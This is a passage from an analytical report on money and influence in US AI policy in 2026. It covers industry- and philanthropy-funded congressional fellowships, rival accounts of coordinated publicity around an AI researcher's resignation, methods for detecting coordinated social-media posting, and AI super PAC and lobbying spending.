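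The AAAS departed from this model in 2023 with a special group of AI fellows. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the money, according to the Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, which reports on another Politico investigation. Other AAAS technology programmes had relied mainly on the federal government and scientific foundations.

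Open Philanthropy supplied much more than 35 percent of Horizon's early budget, so Horizon's scheme looks worse if judged only by dependence on a donor. The AAAS scheme looks worse under the House's test of benefit to a sponsor, because the five companies sell AI and would gain or lose directly from legislation. It would be inconsistent to call only one of the schemes infiltration, since both had a nonprofit between the donors and the fellows, and there is about equally little evidence of what the donors obtained.

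Companies also have cheaper ways to reach staff. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies. The aides worked for members preparing AI legislation, and the companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws. A trip is a weaker tie than a year-long placement, but it connects the aides directly to businesses that the legislation would affect.

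### Scarce expertise or a tilted agenda

Fellowships are meant to fill a real shortage of staff who specialize in AI. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign Congress is...*, could find no House member with an aide who worked only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was about to hire the first. His new aide will be called a fellow but will be a member of his staff, so an analyst who searched for "fellow" would mistake the job for a fellowship placement. In other offices, aides cover AI along with other subjects, and most technical knowledge comes from committee staff.

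Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* recounts that Congress's own expert body, the Office of Technology Assessment, produced some 750 reports in 23 years under a politically balanced board of legislators before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. Lobbyists and outside groups have filled much of the gap. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, while a year's salaries and stipends for 35 ordinary Horizon fellows would cost about $4.6 million at the 2026 rates. If the alternative to a fellow is a briefing from a company's lobbyist, the fellow may well be the more independent source.

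Fellows work on more than catastrophic risks. Zwetsloot's examples from the early classes include auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa, and a programme that sent out free COVID tests. Horizon chose these examples itself, but a source close to Horizon also told the Washington Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and of export controls, and some have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI. Horizon runs a workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank. According to Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026), many past participants have gone on to the foundation's own fellowship for conservatives or to one of Horizon's programmes.

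None of this answers the critics' more careful argument, which doesn't depend on the fellows being biased. In 2006, the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff proposed that lobbying works mostly as a subsidy. Lobbyists seldom change legislators' minds, but they supply research and labour to legislators who already agree with them, who can then do more on that subject. A free full-time employee is clearly a subsidy. Suppose five senators care equally about AI's long-term risks and its effects on wages, and a donor pays for an expert on long-term risks in each office. All five will probably do more on those risks, even if no senator changes an opinion and every fellow follows the senator's orders. An analyst looking for this effect should count hours, hearings and draft bills by subject, because votes wouldn't show it. Fellowships that pay journalists to cover AI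 raise the same issue for newsrooms.

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks outside fellowships do more good than harm, especially when the experts stay in government. But he asked Transformer why Congress relies on others for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Zwetsloot also thinks government needs its own experts and that fellowships are not a long-term solution. A modern Office of Technology Assessment would cost about $100 million a year, by one estimate. Congress could easily afford that, but Kosar notes that voters tend to think it already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for hiring more.

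## Jacob Coxon's resignation: two rival accounts of who was behind the publicity

In September 2026, funded journalism became part of a larger argument about whether someone had organised a wave of public alarm over AI. The argument began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI and since the summer at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build self-improving superintelligence.

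Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, put his audience at 100 million people within two days. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn. Twelve days later the figure was 173 million, so nearly all of the attention came in the first five days. (X counts views, and one person can view a post several times, so the number of people was probably a good deal smaller.)

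Anthropic's own staff added to the publicity. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published an essay on slowing AI development. Journalists need no prompting to report that a company's leaders agree with someone who has just accused them of gambling with people's lives. The leaders' agreement also made some people suspicious.

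### Goertzel's case for a playbook

A week after the resignation, Goertzel (2026) argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that effective altruists had orchestrated the publicity. Ben Goertzel leads SingularityNET, a project that aims to build human-level AI. He described Coxon as a long-time believer in AI doom who took jobs at the labs and then chose when to speak out, backed by an experienced network.

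The evidence is mostly biographical. In 2021, before working on the most advanced language models, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 he received $20,159 from a Good Ventures scholarship programme. Goertzel adds that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that Open Philanthropy funded, had advised people for years to join the labs and change them from within. Coxon also told Time magazine that he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario.

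Goertzel's information about the scholarship comes from the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings, and Goertzel admits that the exact sum is "online gossip" because the records no longer seem to be public. The foundation's tax returns should show the amount.

If the details are right, they are decent evidence that Coxon shared an outlook with these funders in 2022. They are poor evidence that he depended on the funders, since he then drew a lab's salary for three years, and they don't show that anyone planned anything in 2026. The Newspeak House tie is weaker still, because the funds gave their money to the college, not to Coxon. 80,000 Hours publishes its advice, so people can follow it without contacting the organisation.

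Goertzel makes one good point that holds whether or not anyone coordinated the publicity. If Coxon already feared superintelligence when he joined OpenAI, he didn't get the fear from the labs' secrets, and his resignation is weaker evidence that those secrets are frightening. This is the selection problem from the studies of corporate boards, and it applies to Hubinger too, since people who go into alignment research tend to be worried already. But someone who was worried before he joined can still report accurately what he saw there.

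Coxon wrote in his posts that the resignation was "not a marketing stunt". Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he also told Axios he would not profit if his warnings raised Anthropic's value, because he had left before his shares vested. Goertzel says he was two months short. Anthropic is about to go public, so Coxon may have given up a lot of money, which suggests he meant what he wrote. But this doesn't answer Goertzel's charge, because a sincere person can also plan a publicity campaign. Goertzel himself thinks Coxon's fears are heartfelt.

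### The first half hour

The timing of the early reposts is a better argument for planning. MindStudio's *The Anthropic Whistleblower Post* collects the claims from online discussion, though not very carefully, since it calls Coxon "Jacob Kaczynski" throughout. By its account, the announcement was reposted by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode after about six minutes, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project after about ten, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network within minutes, and a programme officer at Coefficient Giving after 27. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive with quotes from Coxon at almost the same time as his posts.

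Coxon had few followers that evening, so it would be surprising if several people in AI policy had found his posts so quickly by chance. If the times are right, Coxon had prepared the announcement with a newspaper and quite possibly told a few people in advance. That would be coordination, but of a very ordinary kind, since people who leave a job in protest often speak to a reporter first. It also wouldn't explain the scale of the response, because a handful of policy staff can't produce 170 million views. MindStudio treats Coxon's gain of more than 100,000 followers within hours as a sign that the spread wasn't organic, but an unknown person whose post suddenly reaches that many readers will gain followers quickly.

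MindStudio also notes that the early reposters' organisations get money from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund or, in one case, belong to Coefficient Giving, and that investors in Anthropic finance both. The fact is less telling than it looks, because these two funders supply most of the field's money. Suppose that 90 percent of AI safety policy groups have such a link. The chance that four groups picked at random would all have one is then

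0.9⁴ = 0.66.

An analyst would expect to find the link whether or not anybody had planned the reposts.

The motive is also unclear, because Coxon's posts attacked a company in which these donors had invested. Critics answer that regulation would entrench Anthropic and OpenAI by keeping out newcomers. That is plausible for a licensing system, but much less so for Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, which MindStudio says might benefit from the publicity. Such a ban would fall hardest on the companies closest to building superintelligence.

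### Tarbell and the reporters it pays

The Washington Examiner extended the charge to the press. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, claimed that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI. One of the organisations under scrutiny was the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places fellows in newsrooms and gives reporters grants. "Allies" could mean Anthropic's staff, its shareholders, or people who merely agree with it, and each meaning would require different evidence.

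Readers can learn about some of the grants from the stories themselves. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account, describes a line at the end of articles that credits Tarbell's support, and complains that most readers scroll past it. MindStudio repeats a claim that some arrangements are not clearly disclosed. Even a clear credit names Tarbell but not its donors, so a reader would have to look them up to learn that Coefficient Giving has reportedly paid for some of the fellowships.

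Tarbell's policy is that newsrooms keep editorial control and donors have no say over stories, which is a reasonable safeguard against donors dictating headlines. As with congressional fellows, though, donors who pay for more reporters on a subject will get more stories about it, however independent each reporter is. If The Dossier's figure of $7,600 a story is right, a million dollars would pay for about 130 stories.

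A critic could test whether Tarbell grants amplified the story in September by comparing two figures: the share of the first week's stories about Coxon that came from Tarbell-funded reporters, and those reporters' share of AI coverage in the month before. A much higher share of the Coxon stories would suggest that the grants had amplified the story. But the Associated Press, Axios, Time and The Wall Street Journal all covered Coxon, and few newsrooms would have ignored a post with that many readers.

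Some of the safety movement's publicity is planned openly. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted the Future of Life Institute's head of communications, who named Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders among the endorsers of a shared declaration on AI policy. Labour unions and a conservative think tank also signed it. As with a joint paper, agreeing on the text took some coordination but not a shared outlook. The newspaper noted that these new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

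### Johnston's map of the backlash

Tyler Johnston thinks the campaign against Coxon and his supporters was the more suspicious one. He published his analysis, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), on 25 September in Model Republic, which the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies, runs.

Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the case against AI safety. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others attacked METR, as Bass did, or argued that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Versions of these arguments had long circulated. Roytburg had reported David Sacks's complaint about billionaire-funded doomers ten months earlier. But Johnston found that each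 line of attack spiked immediately after the resignation.

Johnston attributes much of the activity to a cluster of connected accounts whose owners have links to AI companies, the Trump administration or people who do political work for them. The cluster includes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast and several advocacy groups, among them Innovation Council Action. He also points out that the White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

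Innovation Council Action's funding is hard to map. The group is a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that can campaign on policy without publicly naming its donors, so outsiders can't show how much of its money comes from AI companies. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reports that Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, runs the group, that Sacks endorsed it, and that it claimed to have $100 million. Transformer also found a defunct political action committee and a YouTube video that flopped, so the claimed budget may be a poor guide to the group's influence. The Tarbell Center publishes Transformer, so a critic of Tarbell may want a second source.

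Johnston admits that some of the heaviest posters have no known industry ties, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, the self-described "Health Ranger". A few critics are on the left, like Jim Stewartson, who dismisses safety fears as industry hype. These critics attacked AI safety without any link that Johnston could find, which weakens the idea of a single campaign. Johnston also grants that well-funded groups are spreading warnings about AI and that they deserve scepticism.

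Johnston himself has ties to the safety side. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) describes how Nathan Calvin of Encode received a strange press inquiry in April and forwarded it to Johnston, who investigated it. Johnston had therefore worked with one of the first people to repost Coxon. This doesn't make his count of posts wrong, but his own rules would put him on a map of the safety side.

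### One standard for both accounts

| Question | Goertzel on the resignation | Johnston on the backlash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How did he choose whom to study? | Started from Coxon and looked for connections | Searched for the attacks and picked accounts that made them |
| What counts as a tie? | A fellowship, a scholarship, a grant to the college that hosted him | Jobs, funding, political roles, a podcast's connections |
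| Is there a baseline? | No | The same accounts' earlier posts, but no comparison group |
| Is there direct evidence of planning? | None from the network; the newspaper exclusive suggests that Coxon prepared his own announcement | None for the posts in September |

Goertzel's method is flawed because he chose Coxon's ties to effective altruism to fit an explanation he already had. Coxon also won a silver medal for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied at Trinity College, Cambridge, worked in biostatistics and spent years at OpenAI. A map based on any of these would have put him in a different network. To show that the ties to effective altruism mattered, Goertzel would have to compare Coxon with other researchers at the labs, including those with similar backgrounds who stayed.

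Johnston's sample is much larger, and daily counts are better evidence than one man's biography. But he picked accounts because they made these attacks, so their attacks would be expected to rise after a major event with or without a campaign. The rise shows when they posted, but to learn why, an analyst would need a sample of everyone who posted about AI safety that month, including its defenders, and would have to compare how common industry ties were among the attackers and the rest.

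Some of the attackers' funding ties are closer than Coxon's. Someone who works for an industry-funded group and posts its arguments is doing a job, whereas someone who received a scholarship in 2022 is free to say anything in 2026. Johnston therefore has better evidence of dependence for some of the accounts he cites than Goertzel has for Coxon. But both infer coordination from people with common interests behaving alike.

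### Why many people post at once

Common attention can produce the same pattern, because dozens of people who read the same essay and dislike the same proposal can attack it in the same week without coordinating. Johnston cites a Blue Rose Research poll in which AI's importance to the public rose more in a week than in the previous year. Many people who already had opinions about AI wanted to comment, and their arguments were ready. More than a thousand lab employees had backed a slower pace in July, and the story about billionaire donors dated from at least 2025. Johnston himself thinks critics probably began criticizing METR because Amodei's essay presented METR as a model.

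Coincidences in time are also more common than people expect. Suppose that 50 people each post once about a piece of news, independently, at a random moment within six hours. They form 1,225 pairs, and the chance that a given pair posts within a minute of each other is

1 − (359/360)² = 0.0055.

That makes about seven such pairs on average, and a critic could present any of them as suspicious. A pair that coincides repeatedly is far more informative. If the same 50 people comment on two separate pieces of news, an average of only 0.04 pairs should coincide both times by chance, so even one would be worth a closer look.

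This holds only if posts are spread evenly, but people post in a burst when a story breaks. If all 50 post within an hour, about 40 pairs will post within a minute of each other by chance, and one or two pairs will do so on both occasions. A fair null model has to reproduce the burst, for example by keeping the posting times and shuffling which account wrote each post.

An analyst could easily compare how fast Calvin, Kokotajlo and Wildeford reposted Coxon with how fast they reposted a hundred other popular posts about AI risk. If they often repost within ten minutes, their speed on 8 September is little evidence that they knew beforehand, but if they usually take hours, somebody probably told them in advance.

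### How researchers detect coordinated posting

Researchers look for hidden campaigns with a projection much like the one used for boards and grants. Diogo Pacheco and colleagues describe a general version in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2021). They record which accounts share a trace, such as an image, a sequence of hashtags or a reposted message, and link accounts whose traces are unusually similar. The trace has to be rare to be useful. If two accounts publish the same odd sentence in the same minute, the match is worth investigating, but a shared repost of Coxon's announcement is almost no evidence of coordination because tens of thousands of people reposted it.

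To test such methods, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. Franziska Keller and colleagues had one in South Korea, where court proceedings produced a list of Twitter accounts that its intelligence service had used to influence the 2012 presidential election. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (2020) found that signs of coordination between accounts distinguished the listed accounts from ordinary users better than the features of individual accounts did. In 2022 David Schoch and colleagues extended the work to the campaigns in Twitter's public archive. On average, 74 percent of the accounts in a campaign had posted or reposted the same message as another account at nearly the same time, which was rare in samples of regular users.

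These methods work best on people who run fake accounts from a script. They would probably miss venture capitalists and policy staff who post an agreed message under their own names and in their own words. They can also flag innocent people, such as supporters who paste a petition's suggested text.

Model Republic's earlier article *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* comes closer to this approach than Johnston's September analysis does. It compared January 2026 posts opposing the AI Overwatch Act, which would have given Congress a veto over some exports. Several accounts, one with 16,000 followers and another with 1.6 million, warned that the bill would take power from the president and undermine America in the AI race. Three of the quoted posts were spread over about 25 hours, so their timing is unremarkable, and the similar wording is better evidence. But the wording could have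 come from a paid brief, a public talking point or one pundit copying another. To tell these apart, an analyst would have to find the earliest use of the wording and ask each account holder whether anyone had paid for the post.

Johnston's investigation of the press inquiry to Calvin came closer to direct evidence. The inquiry came from a "Michael Chen", supposedly a reporter for the news site The Wire by Acutus, and it already included the title of an article he had supposedly not yet written. Tom's Hardware reports that the site's source code contained a system for automated written interviews. This is good evidence of how the site worked, because somebody had to build the system.

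The link from the site to its suspected sponsor is weaker. People had shared its articles on X only four times, and roughly half of those shares came from Patrick Hynes, the president of a public relations firm. The firm lists as a client a consultancy whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC with ties to OpenAI. That chain has as many steps as Goertzel's chain from effective altruist funds to Coxon, and it starts from about two posts. In either case, an invoice or an email from the sponsor would be much more convincing.

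## Industry-funded and accelerationist policy groups mapped by the same rules

Leading the Future is the biggest political group on the industry's side of the fight over AI regulation. It is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so there are better records of Leading the Future than of the social media accounts Johnston studied, and an analyst can map it at least as well as most safety nonprofits.

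Leading the Future, a network started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's spending tracker, puts the network's income at $80.8 million. Almost all of it came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network's main opponent is Public First, a network of super PACs that favours stricter safeguards and has close ties to Anthropic.

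| Giver | Recipient | Amount ($ million) | Public record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | 50 | FEC |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | 25 | FEC |
| SV Angel (Ron Conway's investment firm) | Leading the Future | 0.5 | FEC |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | Leading the Future | 0.1 | FEC |
| Leading the Future | Think Big (supports Democrats) | 20 | FEC |
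| Leading the Future | American Mission (supports Republicans) | 20 | FEC |
| Undisclosed | Build American AI | Undisclosed | None that names all donors |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | 40 | Anthropic's announcement |
| Anthropic employees | Public First super PAC | 3.2 | FEC |
| Public First Action | Public First's three super PACs | 24.3 | FEC |

### One gift on three lines

Even with FEC filings, an analyst can count the same money twice. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers January to March, lists a single contribution of $25 million from A16Z Capital Management, an Andreessen Horowitz company. It also attributes $12.5 million of that contribution to each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The three lines add up to $50 million, but the group received only $25 million.

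This may explain a discrepancy in the press. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, cites FEC filings for a total of $125 million from the firm, its founders and the Brockmans. Counting the firm's $50 million a second time under its founders' names gives exactly that figure:

50 + 50 + 25 = 125.

The match could be a coincidence, but the tracker's figure of $75 million from these donors fits the filings better. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* treats the firm's $50 million as corporate money, whereas White's tracker lists the same gift under the two founders as individuals.

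How donors are counted affects how concentrated the funding looks. If Andreessen Horowitz counts as one donor and the Brockmans as another, the network's Herfindahl index is about 0.48, roughly what two equal donors would produce. This is close to the 0.54 for Weiss-Blatt's list of AI safety funders. Counting the firm's two founders and the two Brockmans separately halves the index to 0.24. The higher figure seems fairer because the firm made its gift as a single payment. On that figure, the objection that a field relies on a few rich people applies about equally to both sides.

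Leading the Future was set up to fund American Mission and Think Big. This open division of work is direct evidence of coordination, so analysts need not infer it from similar behaviour. Both committees also depend on Leading the Future for most of their money. American Mission raised only $250,000 of its own and received about 99 percent of its money from Leading the Future. Think Big raised $5.5 million of its own and received about 78 percent from the same source.

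Build American AI, the network's advocacy arm, is a 501(c)(4), like Innovation Council Action, so it doesn't have to name its donors, and most are not public. Gizmodo's *There’s an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C* reported in late 2025 that the group had announced a $10 million campaign for a federal law to override stricter state rules. Some of the network's spending is also hard to trace. According to an Intercept investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

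### Safety money in the same elections

Safety advocates built a very similar structure a few months later. Public First Action, another 501(c)(4), funds one super PAC for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. According to Gizmodo's account of a New York Times report, AI safety activists, Anthropic employees and donors loosely tied to effective altruism had discussed for some time how to counter Leading the Future. If the report is right, these discussions are direct evidence that people on the safety side coordinated, and much stronger evidence than a shared funder.

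Most of Public First Action's donors are unknown. In Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group said it had raised $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic's disclosed gifts then came to $20 million, so at least three quarters of the money had come from donors the group did not have to identify. Anthropic has since given another $20 million.

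*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending the company's money on elections. If that condition covers both gifts, the $24.3 million that the group passed to its super PACs must have come from other donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* made this argument when the amount was $5.5 million, and noted that Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. The group declined to discuss its donors. Even with the condition, a gift that pays for advocacy lets the group spend more of its other income on elections.

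Safety-aligned election spending is larger than either the critics' picture of a small nonprofit lobby or the picture of safety groups as underdogs might suggest. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on congressional races by mid-October. It also mentions Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, which had raised $11.7 million. Leading the Future's network spent $37.6 million on candidates over the whole election cycle.

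Which side spent more depends on where Public First belongs. Its super PACs had spent $23.3 million by late October, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Assuming that the $48 million includes this spending, the two ways of sorting the groups give opposite results:

| Sorting rule | First group ($ million) | Second group ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By policy position | Wants stricter rules: 48 | Wants lighter rules: 37.6 |
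| By ties to an AI company or its investors | Has such ties: 60.9 | Has none: 24.7 |

The numbers are rough because their dates differ by a few weeks and the comparison omits smaller industry groups. Both rules are defensible, because Public First and Leading the Future want different laws, but critics quoted by the tracker suspect that Anthropic favours policies that would help its business. An analyst shouldn't use the first rule to show that safety groups outspend industry and the second to show that Anthropic is buying the government.

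### Meta, state elections and other boundaries

A map built only from FEC records leaves out much of what Meta has spent, because the FEC doesn't oversee state elections. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) reports that the company put the $65 million into two committees, the American Technology Excellence Project and one for California. *Meta launches 65 million campaign blitz to reshape state AI regulation* describes the first committee as an umbrella for two others, Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats.

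Forge the Future files with the tax authority, and ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* shows that it took in $2.75 million and spent $1.36 million from January to March 2026. Adding this income to Meta's original $65 million could count the same dollars twice, as can happen with regrants between safety funders.

Published totals for AI money in politics vary for the same reasons as totals for AI safety grants. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) gives a figure for federal races. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts gifts from companies and executives on both sides. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* uses a wider list of committees and includes records from the tax authority.

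| Source | What it counts | Total ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citation Needed | Money raised by Leading the Future's network | 80.8 |
| Stan | Spending by all AI super PACs on House and Senate races | 79 |
| Campaign Legal Center | Gifts from AI companies and key individuals to political groups, including those with secret donors | More than 180 |
| Tech Oversight Project | Money raised by 17 committees by June 2026 | More than 237 |

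The Campaign Legal Center puts OpenAI and Anthropic in one category, "Big AI", although their money supports groups that fight each other. Grouping them makes sense for measuring AI companies' influence over elections, but the combined total can't be used as the budget of the campaign against AI regulation. PaidForPolitics' *2026 races* puts outside spending on the House and Senate at $4.0 billion, so AI super PACs supplied about 2 percent of it.

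The trackers also have their own boundary rules. Citation Needed's *Networks* groups committees that share operatives, donors and goals and that pass money to one another. It therefore links Leading the Future to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, through a shared strategist and donor, but keeps them as separate networks. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes a chosen list of committees, grouped when they share funding. Under the usual rule of AI safety's critics, one shared funder is enough to place groups in the same network, so Andreessen Horowitz's gifts would merge the AI and cryptocurrency networks.

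### Safe seats and lost races

Leading the Future supported or opposed candidates in 50 races and Public First in 14. On a map of donors and candidates, Leading the Future would have more than three times as many ties, though it spent about 1.6 times as much. Many of those ties are weak evidence of influence because they connect it to candidates who were going to win anyway.

Fairshake had already used this approach. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that a Fairshake spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Backing the favourites would have produced an excellent record even if the money had no effect. White argues that spending on them still rewards loyalty and makes lawmakers fear the industry. This is plausible, but win rates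 don't measure either effect.

Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the two AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most of it went to primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future opposed Bores and he lost, but Stan notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future's preferred candidate lost the competitive general election race on which it had spent the most, that of the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina.

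The advertisements don't show that the candidates share their backers' views on AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns by both networks and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior" and another that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA". Leading the Future told Axios that an AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition. That would explain why it backs candidates from both parties, but so would wanting allies in office whichever party wins.

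### Lobbyists, trade groups and think tanks

Most of the industry's influence on policy doesn't involve grants. If Coefficient Giving wants someone to explain AI to Congress, it usually has to fund a nonprofit, and the grant appears on a map such as Weiss-Blatt's. Meta can hire its own lobbyists as an ordinary business expense, and a map of nonprofits would include neither the lobbyists nor their salaries.

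American lobbying reports fill part of this gap. Companies have to file them every quarter, listing their total spending, the bills they lobbied on and the agencies they lobbied. Meta reported $26 million for 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported roughly $3 million each. But the reports don't divide spending by subject, so nobody outside Meta knows how much of its total concerned AI rather than taxes, privacy or children's safety online. They also omit most of the cost of public relations, sponsored events and staff who rarely meet officials.

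Unlike companies, American public charities can't support candidates, and they can lose their tax exemption if they lobby too much. Many safety nonprofits are charities, and those that want to do more politically have to set up a second organisation. One campaign may need a charity, a 501(c)(4) and a super PAC, while a company can do its research and lobbying under one name, so the safety side looks more interconnected. Counting nodes would therefore exaggerate the safety side's size, and counting only grants would miss most of the industry side.

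Companies also pay outside groups. NetChoice, a trade group that has sued several states over technology laws, has Amazon, Google and Meta among its members. Chamber of Progress, which leans towards the Democrats, lists Google, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz as partners and promises that partners have no vote or veto over its positions. That promise, like the Tarbell Center's donor policy, rules out direct orders but leaves companies free to choose which groups to support. Trade groups don't have to publish who paid how much. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes much technology regulation, does list its corporate supporters, so it would look more dependent than a rival that kept its donors secret.

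Company donors can also be hard to notice. The American Edge Project, founded in 2019 to argue against stricter rules for technology companies, presented itself as a coalition of many kinds of groups, but its first $4 million reportedly came from Facebook alone. Critics make the same kind of complaint about safety groups that have different names but share one donor, and both cases should get the same test of dependence.

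The industry side also has a board interlock. Andreessen joined the board of Meta, the company behind the state campaigns, in 2008. He also co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future's largest donor. This is good evidence of contact between the two companies, but it doesn't show that they planned their political spending together. Both have an obvious interest in lighter regulation, which would lead them to fund similar groups anyway.

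### Officials with industry ties

Safety funders have mostly placed junior and mid-level staff in government, apart from a few senior people such as Paul Christiano at the AI Safety Institute. The industry's best-connected officials have been more senior. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to become a White House adviser on AI, and Scott Kupor, the firm's first employee, went on to run the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, came from Scale AI, which supplies training data for AI models.

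David Sacks, the critic of the "Doomer Industrial Complex", also had large financial interests in the industry. He joined the White House as an adviser on AI and cryptocurrency while remaining a partner in his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. American law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, unless the government grants a waiver because the interest is too small to influence them. In 2025 Sacks received two waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. According to the first, he and his firm had sold more than $200 million in digital assets, of which at least $85 million was his own.

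In November 2025, The New York Times counted 708 technology investments in Sacks's disclosures. At least 449 were in companies with AI ties that his policies could help, directly or indirectly. The filings classified most of the 449 as software or hardware companies, though many advertised themselves as AI businesses. The waivers did not give the full value of his remaining holdings.

The White House replied that Sacks had dealt with the potential conflicts and that his knowledge of the industry was an asset to the president's agenda. His spokeswoman called the conflict story false. She said he had followed the rules, that government ethics officials had told him to sell some kinds of AI investment but not others, and that the job had cost him money.

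The count of 449 treats a tiny stake and a huge one as equal, just as a node's degree on a grants map ignores the size of each grant. Most software companies now use AI in some way, so under a broad definition almost any technology investor could have hundreds of AI ties. Even so, an official who personally owns shares in companies he makes policy for has a closer financial tie than an evaluator whose donor may own such shares, so if Bass's chain from Anthropic's stock to METR deserves scrutiny, Sacks's holdings deserve more.

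Brennan Center (2025) found that much of the administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, echoed the industry lobbyists' talking points. The similarity is evidence of a shared outlook. It could have come from lobbying, from officials who already held these views when they worked in the industry, or from a president who wanted deregulation in any case. As with RAND and Biden's executive order, the best evidence would be drafts showing who proposed each provision.

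### Company money and company authors

Companies also have a large role in AI research. In 2021, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that more than half of the computer science professors whose funding they could trace at four leading North American universities had received money from large technology companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in Science in 2023 that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with a company author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020, and that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021.

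Newer estimates of industry's role in AI differ widely depending on what is measured. Stanford's 2025 AI Index attributed nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from about 60 percent in 2023. In a December 2025 paper, Max Gnewuch and colleagues instead measured funding, using about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. The share of papers with industry funding rose from less than 2 percent in 2015 to more than 11 percent in 2020. Their data end in 2022, before most of the recent growth in AI spending.

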